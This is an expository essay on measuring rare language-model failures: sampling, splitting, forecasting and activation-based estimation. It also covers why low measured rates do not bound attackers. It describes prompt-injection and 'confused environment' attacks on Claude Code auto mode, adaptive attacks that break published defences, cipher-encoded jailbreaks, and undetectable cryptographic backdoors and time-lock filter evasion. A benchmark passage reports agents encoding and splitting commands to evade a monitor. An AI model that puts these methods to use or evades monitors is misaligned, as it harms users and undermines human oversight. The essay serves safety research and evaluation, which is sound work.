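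Rare failures can be estimated without an unsafe version of the model if a program can score how extreme an output is. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues studied how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and favoured endings that made the story harder to read. After reweighting the results to correct for this preference, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with the same amount of generated text, about 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

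Many of the extreme stories were repetitive nonsense, including one that repeated "ru" dozens of times. A tester who expected hard-to-read stories to have long words in complicated sentences, and searched only for those, might have missed them.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

An event with a probability of 10^-6 may consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened. A researcher can start with 1,000 samples, keep the 100 or so that pass the first stage, copy them until there are 1,000 again, and let the copies develop differently. After six rounds, the product of the six measured pass rates estimates the probability of the event. This takes about 6,000 partial runs, while a million ordinary samples would contain the event about once.

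This technique, called splitting, requires a score that shows which samples are getting closer to failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it while a model is writing. Suppose the model has started 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 look suspicious. The program can replace those 10 with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy weighs 0.00002. It cuts the other 990 down to 500 and gives them the remaining weight. If five of the suspicious copies end in failure and none of the other responses do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

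The estimate is right on average no matter how the program decides which responses look suspicious, but deciding badly makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic stories from another small story-writing model. In a reference run of about a million plain samples, the rate was 1.24 × 10^-5, or only 13 toxic stories.

The best versions of the method were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. They grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activity at first, and later by a toxicity score. Using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because it is hard to tell from the first few words of a story how it will end. Even with the best version, estimates from separate runs of 14,336 samples typically differed from their average by more than the rate being estimated.

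The same study tested the method on jailbreaks of a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure fairly easily.

A clearer advantage is that researchers can reuse the samples if they change their definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a run, the true rate rose to 2.89 × 10^-4, and their estimates were within 15% of it. Angell and colleagues' method underestimated it by 58%, because it had concentrated on outputs that were failures under the old definition.

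### Forecasting from the worst queries

Testers can also learn from queries that came close to failing. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one in a million chance of answering. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can often calculate it without waiting for a failure, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a particular harmful sentence gives the probability that the model will produce that sentence.

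They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. Suppose the highest is 10^-8 among 10 test queries and 10^-4 among 100. Ten times as many queries halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the highest will be 10^-2 among 1,000 queries and 10^-1 among 10,000. A tester who sampled one response to each of the 100 queries would almost certainly see no failures, yet the worst of the 10,000 queries would fail about one time in ten.

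This pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). For many distributions, the share of queries with a score above ψ roughly follows

log(share) = aψ + b

when ψ is large. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

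In the misuse experiments, another model wrote queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

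A forecast that relies on only ten scores can change a lot with the choice of test queries. It also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Imprecise forecasts can still be useful. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* reports that, in cases where the choice of model for generating test attacks mattered, using forecasts to choose led to the best model 79% of the time.

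### Making the model worse and extrapolating back

Developers usually have an older or less safe version of a model that fails more often. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the token scores of a model with those of a less safe variant. They measure how often several blends fail, fit a line to the logarithms of those rates, and extend it to estimate the safer model's failure rate. For rare harmful behaviour in the small model Qwen 3 4B, this took 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

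The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) requires checking the outputs of only one altered model. It starts with a base model and a version fine-tuned (given extra training) to avoid a particular failure. In the paper's main example, the model must write code that compares two secret passwords, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

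The fine-tuning made some tokens less likely and others more likely. The researchers reverse this change and can push it further, using

log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base − log p_tuned) + a constant,

where p_α is the probability that the altered model gives to a token, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Larger values give models that fail more and more often.

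The researchers then choose an α large enough to produce enough failures to count, but not so large that almost every output fails, because the rate then can't keep rising along a straight line. They choose it by measuring how far the altered model's outputs have moved from those of the base model, which they can do without checking any outputs for failures.

In the main example, the researchers chose α = 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. They also use these failures to find the slope of the line. For each failing output, they calculate how quickly its log-probability rises with α. The average over all failing outputs equals the slope of the log failure rate at α = 4.5, so they don't need to measure a second altered model.

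Suppose each step in α multiplies the failure rate by 5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps below α = 4.5, where the rate is 12%, so its estimated rate is 12% divided by 5^5.5, or about 1.7 × 10^-5. If the true factor were 6, the rate would be about 6.3 × 10^-6. A small error in the slope therefore produces a larger error in the estimate, and any curvature in the trend would add to it.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. The study includes only rates for which plain sampling had found at least five failures, so it doesn't show how the method performs on rarer failures.

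They also applied importance sampling to the same outputs and ran into the problem described in the chatbot example. Importance sampling worked well for short pieces of code, which could fail in only one way. Longer functions could fail in several ways, and sometimes the altered model rarely produced the failures that mattered. In one case the true rate was 1.2 × 10^-4, and none of the programs that had failed in plain sampling appeared among the altered model's failures. The importance sampling estimate was about 75 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high. When the altered model did produce nearly all the relevant failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and one extrapolated estimate was five times too high.

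### Estimating from a network's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate failure rates without finding any failures. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, and "failure" means producing one particular output. Nobody knows how to find an input that fails, but the function behaves like a random one, so the failure probability is about 2^-256. Cryptographers derive tiny probabilities by similar arguments.

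ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives deceptive alignment as one motivation, in which a model behaves well only while it believes it is in training. Testers might never write the input that makes such a model misbehave. They could instead define a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might meet, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over that distribution. They would have to define "catastrophic" strictly enough that a harmless model could not meet the definition by accident.

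A developer could also train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training the model to lower an estimate based on the network's internals might reduce failures that nobody has found.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea for ARC on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs, such as strings of English words in no particular order, and asked how often the network would choose a particular token as the most likely next one. They picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion (2^32) samples. Each estimation method could run the network only about 65,000 (2^16) times, so plain sampling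 would almost always have returned zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One calculated how much each input token contributed to the target output and sampled the helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time with a technique borrowed from a jailbreak search.

The other two used activation extrapolation. Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. The main version splits the activations just before the output into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and the other containing everything else. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial runs that would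 produce the target token. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored each method with a penalty that is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
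| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best method was not very accurate. Its penalty of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high.

The experiment counted against ARC's approach, because the methods inspired by its ideas did worse than importance sampling. Giving the recombination method many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it still did worse. The method assumes that the two parts of the activations are independent, which they are not. These were early experiments with simple methods, though, and in the SHA-256 example importance sampling would have found nothing.

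Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that these scores depend on information nobody would have in a real application. Many estimates were exactly zero, which would give an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu use a penalty that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

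Splitting can also be applied to a model's activations. The method starts with artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It repeatedly keeps those closest to producing the target token and adds slightly altered copies of them. On the same tests, it often beat the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting estimate can be far too low if the fitted distribution is wrong for extreme activations, as happened with random strings of hexadecimal characters.

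ARC has since adopted a more general goal, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, it should be possible to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as by sampling, with the same amount of computation. The weight-based method may use extra information about how the network works.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to estimate rare failures. If the true rate is 10^-9, a method that always estimates zero has a lower mean squared error than sampling with 65,536 runs. ARC's hope depends on methods that also give a useful estimate when sampling finds no failures.

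Parulekar and Liu describe some theoretical progress by Wu and colleagues (2026), whose method applies to wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. It calculates the average, spread and finer features of the activations without running any samples, and it can outperform sampling, including on rare events. But training gives a network structure that random weights don't have, whereas the SHA-256 example works only because the function has no structure that matters for the estimate.

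### What the estimates depend on

Researchers have mostly checked these methods where a very large plain sample could supply the answer.

| Study | Lowest rates checked | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | about 10^-9 | 4.3 billion plain samples |
| Liu and colleagues | about 10^-5 | about 1 million plain samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | a few in 100,000 | direct counts of at least 5 failures |
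| Angell and colleagues | about 10^-4 | plain sampling |

Even a failure rate of 10^-9 is only about 2^-30. At that rate, 4.3 billion samples contain about four failures, so the reference figure estimated from them is uncertain. A method that works at 10^-9 may also work at 10^-20, but plain sampling could not confirm that.

All the estimates require a stated distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, which made the weights for importance sampling easy to calculate, but the tokens in real requests aren't independent. Angell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues fixed the prompt, so each of their estimates applies to one prompt. To get a failure rate for a whole service, a developer would also need to know how often users send each kind of prompt.

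Someone also has to be able to recognise a failure, and reweighting can greatly increase the effect of a judge's mistakes on the estimate. In the chatbot example, each harmful answer in the rare language adds 2 × 10^-7 to the estimate, while a false alarm on any other request adds 2 × 10^-3, which is 10,000 times as much.

The methods that start from failures or near-failures also need these to be connected in some way to the failures being estimated. Dorman and colleagues warn that if a property is almost always absent, researchers must construct a score that rises smoothly as an output gets closer to having it. Constructing such a score may be impossible for a hidden trigger.

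Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains an exact 128-bit password. It responds as normally to an input with 127 correct bits as to one with none, so splitting has no intermediate stages to use. Importance sampling would require guessing the password. The ten worst queries in a test would reveal nothing about the password, and an altered model might fail more often for unrelated reasons. A method that estimates the failure rate from the network's internals might detect the part that checks the password, but Wu and Hilton's experiments did not test this.

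## Why does a low measured rate not limit an attacker?

A low failure rate on a tester's inputs does not limit an attacker, who can look for the inputs that fail.

### Average-case and worst-case rates

If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Suppose the model fails on one in 10^60 of them. Nobody will see a failure by testing random prompts, but 10^40 prompts make the model fail, and an attacker needs only one.

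Let p_A be the chance that an input chosen by attacker A makes the model fail. The worst-case rate is the highest p_A that any attacker with a given budget can reach. A tester who draws inputs at random counts as an attacker, and the average-case rate is that tester's p_A. The worst-case rate is therefore at least as high as the average-case rate, and it can be as high as 1. A measured success rate is only a lower limit on the worst-case rate, so it can't provide the upper limit that a security claim needs.

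Failing prompts are usually much easier to find than a cipher's key, because the model's replies show whether the attacker is getting closer. A lock with 20 dials of ten digits has 10^20 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 200 tries. Cryptographers design ciphers so that a key with one wrong bit looks as wrong as any other wrong key. Language models lack this property, so a slightly different wording can make a harmful answer slightly more likely, and an attacker can keep the changes that help.

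### The attacks on auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's commands, so the user no longer has to approve each one. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that the checker for Opus 5 is Sonnet 5. The checker sees the agent's commands but not the files and web pages they return, because these could contain instructions aimed at the checker.

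The announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes the Trajectory Labs test, in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. But the attacks were tuned to an older model, Opus 4.7, so Opus 5 faced no attack designed for it.

The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a similar automatic check switched on. They succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models without auto mode, or about twice in total if three models each faced 720 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the test is weak evidence of how well auto mode works when an attack gets past the model. In a separate test, Apollo Research wrote attacks to find gaps in the checker, which missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened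 it.

The day after the announcement, Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent that. On August 12, veganmosfet reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 6 of 10 trials.

Two weeks later, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published another in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). The user only asks for a summary of a web page. The page leads the agent to run the attacker's code through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Along the way, the agent correctly refuses to run a suspicious program and writes its own replacement, which Rehberger had planned for. Crosley gives the number of runs in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

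| Attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios | 720 | 0 |
| veganmosfet | 10 | 6 |
| Rehberger, main version | 5 | 3 |
| Rehberger, second version, first setup | 5 | 3 |
| Rehberger, second version, second setup | 5 | 4 |

Even five runs are enough to show that the attack works. With three successes in five runs, the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 19% on the true success rate. Showing that no attack works is far harder, because a tester would have to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

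Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack is not a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an instruction planted by the attacker. Willison calls it a "confused environment attack". Trajectory Labs' result of zero for prompt injection may therefore be accurate for the category tested, but it does not cover Rehberger's attack, which can still run the attacker's code on a user's computer. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command.

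Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the company's description, "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". According to Crosley, Anthropic considers the real boundary to be operating-system isolation and limits on network access, which restrict the damage whichever attack succeeds. This position is sensible, and the August announcement did say that auto mode does not eliminate risk. But Rehberger thinks the position fits badly with publicising a 0.00% success rate, and he has a point, since many readers would take that figure for a guarantee.

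In September, Anthropic released an update that stops auto mode from approving several kinds of risky action by itself. Crosley found nothing in the release notes to show whether the update would have prevented Rehberger's attack.

Other developers' agents have the same weakness. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that worked on Claude Code running several earlier models in auto mode, and on Codex running GPT-5.5. The attacker hides instructions in a software library's source code, and the agent reads them when a user asks it to check the library for security flaws.

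### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Rehberger and veganmosfet each attacked one product. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores how well each one works against the defence, and uses the best to propose the next batch.

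| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a protective text found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on known attacks | every case tested |
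| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate detector | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | uses a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | every case tested |
| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

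A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two defences at the top of the table. These rates were accurate for those attacks, but training a model on known attacks, or writing a warning that stops them, can lower the rate on a fixed list without making new attacks much harder to find.

MELON's second run replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the agent has read. MELON flags any action the agent takes in both runs, because that action probably came from planted instructions. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that tell the agent to skip the harmful action whenever it is summarising. Unlike a cipher, MELON has no secret key to protect it once its design is public.

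People did even better than the programs. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search broke 69%. The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

The study measured whether each defence could be broken, not how little computation that would take. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, though they write that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors within 24 hours should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense. Their example of a slow attack is an older automated one that makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. That is about 2^18, which a cryptographer would consider extremely fast.

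### Backdoors that only their owner can trigger

An attacker who trains the model can make the gap between average and worst case as wide as cryptography allows. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved without the bank finding out.

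It can do this with a digital signature scheme. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many others.

The company builds the public-key check into the model. The model treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of various amounts, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan; otherwise, it gives its normal answer.

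Suppose each application has exactly one valid signature, 256 bits long. A random application then triggers the backdoor with probability 2^-256, but the company can calculate the signature and trigger it every time. The trigger rate is therefore negligible in the cryptographic sense in the average case, but 1 in the worst case. The bank will measure the same error rate as for a model without the backdoor, however many ordinary applications it tests.

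In this version, an expert who reads the model's code might notice that it checks signatures, but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor. A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues hides the backdoor even from someone who can see all the weights and training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and method, but replaces the random numbers that set the first layer of weights with numbers that only look random. Detecting the difference would require solving the kind of lattice problem that post-quantum cryptography relies on.

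The second construction covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, and anyone who sees how one input was altered can use the backdoor by making the same change to other inputs. A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), combines signatures with obfuscation, a cryptographic way of rewriting a program to hide how it works. The backdoor is then undetectable from the rewritten network, and seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

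The bank could retrain the model a little to try to destroy the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary further training does not change. The bank could also run the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But a trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a trigger that survives it, and too much noise makes the model useless for honest applicants.

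### Filters and time-lock puzzles

Developers often put a small filter that uses little compute in front of a model to reject harmful prompts. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

In the best-known puzzle, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes p and q. No one has published a much faster way to solve it without the primes, and extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the previous result. But the puzzle's maker knows the primes. Squaring r t times raises it to the power 2^t, and the maker can shorten the work by replacing that exponent with its remainder after division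 by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver has to start from 2 and square ten times, modulo 77. The maker calculates that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 6 × 10 = 60, then computes 2^4 = 16. Both get 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, the maker can still find the answer quickly, and can make the solver take as long as the maker likes by choosing a large enough t.

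The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. After some processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker gives it these bits instead, and it writes a prompt that reads like any other.

Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one. Any user can make such a prompt, because it doesn't require a secret shared with the model. Ordinary prompts almost never trigger the model's harmful mode, so a test that uses them would almost certainly miss it.

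A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model. It assumes that judging whether an answer is harmful takes far more computation than the filter has, as it might for a business plan whose effects only become clear later. Ball and colleagues accept that a filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a program that stops an agent from emailing addresses outside the company.

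The paper also tests real filters with a much cruder trick, a simple letter-shifting cipher. Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts as written and 88% after they were encoded. A filter that decoded the cipher first would probably catch many more, so the experiment mainly shows how weak small filters can be.

### Do the theorems describe real models?

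The two papers prove that models with a signature check or a puzzle solver inside them can exist. Neither shows that ordinary training produces such a model, and there is no obvious reason why it would. A planted backdoor is mostly a concern for people who use a model from a trainer they don't trust.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the filtering paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. They answer that flaws which first looked artificial have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a good reason to take theoretical flaws seriously, but we can't tell from one example how often they lead to attacks, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that never did.

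The theorem about prompt filters also requires the filter to be much weaker than the model and to have no access to the model's weights. A developer who filters its own model can avoid both conditions by paying for a stronger filter and letting it read the model's internal activity. Auto mode's checker is itself a capable model, and Rehberger got past it without any cryptography, so the theorem is a poor explanation of why today's filters fail.

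Ordinary failures are worse than planted ones in one respect, because an attacker needs no secret key to find them. But the attacker does have to search for them, and the effort this takes is measurable.

### Expert time as a measure of security

Attackers pay for their queries, can lose their accounts and may be noticed. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, much as a bank card locks after three wrong PINs. This cutoff limits an attacker who has to experiment on the victim's computer.

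A low measured rate does little to limit an attacker who can practise first. Claude Code is a public product, so an attacker can practise on a private copy with the same default settings and send the victim only the finished attack. Anthropic can still look for suspicious activity, because the practice runs go through its servers. If the model's weights are public, nobody can monitor the practice runs, and the attack becomes much more like offline guessing.

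One way to measure how hard a model is to attack is to record how long skilled people need to find an attack that works. In December 2025, AISI reported these times for two models released six months apart. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, which is a method that works on many different harmful requests in that area. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

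The increase is about fortyfold, or a little over five bits on the cryptographic scale. This is still an improvement, because many casual attackers would give up long before 7 hours. But the barrier is low for a determined attacker, since 7 hours of work costs $1,400 if an expert charges $200 an hour.

Expert time is closer to a cryptographer's attack budget than a success rate is, but the attacker has to spend it only once. A universal jailbreak works for everyone who gets a copy until the developer blocks it, whereas someone who finds one AES key has to start again for the next. The time needed also depends on the experts and their tools, and automated attackers such as Shade are improving.

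Sometimes the agent itself looks for a way around its monitor. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each require an action the monitor forbids. The agents know about the monitor but are not told to evade it. Given three tries, the worst-behaved agents attempted to evade it in up to 98% of tasks, and the success rate reached 88%. They encoded commands, split forbidden actions into smaller steps, or kept trying until their earlier attempts were no longer visible to the monitor. A monitor that rarely misses a forbidden action in ordinary logs could still fail often when an agent has a reason to evade it.

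## Can many unreliable parts make a reliable whole?

Many unreliable parts can make a very reliable whole if they fail independently. Cryptographers get independence by drawing new random numbers for each part. Copies of a trained model, and even different models, often make the same mistakes. Repetition does not remove a mistake that all the parts share.

### Testing whether a number is prime

RSA needs large primes, and programs usually find them by picking random numbers and running the Miller-Rabin test on each. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. It picks a random number below n, called the base, raises it to the power d, and keeps only the remainder after division by n. It then squares the result up to s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first result is 1 or one of the results is n − 1. If neither happens,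 n is certainly composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers.

Suppose n = 91, which is 7 × 13. Then n − 1 = 2 × 45, so the program only has to compute the 45th power. With base 2 the remainder is 57, which proves that 91 is composite. With base 10 the remainder is 90, so 91 passes. It passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases, or 20%.

Mathematicians have proved that any given composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases. A program that runs 64 rounds with independent random bases therefore accepts a composite number with probability at most (1/4)^64 = 2^-128. This holds even if an attacker chooses the number, provided they can't predict the bases.

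Failing a single round of a primality test proves that a number is composite, however many other rounds it has passed. One answer from a model rarely proves that its other answers are wrong, so people who repeat a question usually choose the most common answer.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

Suppose a program asks a model the same question until one answer is k votes ahead. Each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the right answer wins, and this second sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely, because it has k more right votes than the first. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so

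P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 2^6.6. A lead of 20 votes brings it below 2^-128, and reaching that lead takes little more than 20 votes on average.

Now suppose that on one question in 10,000 the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

| Required lead k | Failure rate, independent errors only | Failure rate with the shared error |
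|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 20 | about 2^-132.6 | 1 in 10,000 |

No value of k brings the total below one in 10,000, or about 2^-13.3. The shared error is also hard to notice in advance because it raises a single vote's error rate only from 1% to 1.01%.

Voting can also make errors more likely. If each vote on a question is wrong 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time when voting continues until one answer leads by 3, and 99.97% of the time when the required lead is 20. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as one model casts more votes, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

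### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so it had practically no chance of finishing without voting.

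The researchers asked the model for each move separately. Each request gave the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The program discarded badly formatted replies and replies longer than 750 tokens, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. The program solved the puzzle without error.

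At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the voting formula gives a failure rate of about 10^-9 per move, or 0.1% for the whole puzzle. The run itself had no errors in about a million moves, which by the rule of three gives a weaker upper bound of 3 × 10^-6 per move.

The errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors. An earlier check had missed the problem because its sample was too small. Two runs on the same 10,000 moves had no shared errors, but independence predicts only about 0.01 in a sample of that size. Even if shared errors were 50 times as frequent, there would probably have been none.

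Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The lists of disks ran from bottom to top, but in the wrong replies the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk and put disk 13 on that peg. Some of these replies listed disk 13 first and others last. The program counted only exact matches, so it treated them as two different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted their votes together against the right answer.

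The puzzle suits voting unusually well because every move has one correct answer and the model only has to follow a given strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method to planning is future work, since good plans can differ and a program can't count votes by exact match. The same difficulty applies to many alignment-relevant properties, such as honesty, because two honest replies to a question rarely use the same words.

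### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers tried to get independent failures from software before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random test cases.

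Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

We can use the published counts to calculate how much voting would have helped. The figures below are averages over all possible groups of three programs, and a vote counts as a failure if at least two of the three fail.

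| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1.1 |
| Majority of three, with the actual failures | 37 |

Voting would have reduced failures about 19-fold, which is useful but far from the 640-fold improvement that independence predicts.

The students were told not to discuss the project, yet about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some parts of the problem were hard. For example, one task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The shared faults also occurred across both universities, so a similar education at one university can't explain them.

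Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs, and the 19-fold figure depends on the problem and the programmers. But an engineer who assumes independence in a very reliable system needs evidence for it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't provide this evidence at the level of reliability that aircraft need. Joint failures would be even rarer than single failures, which already take too long to observe.

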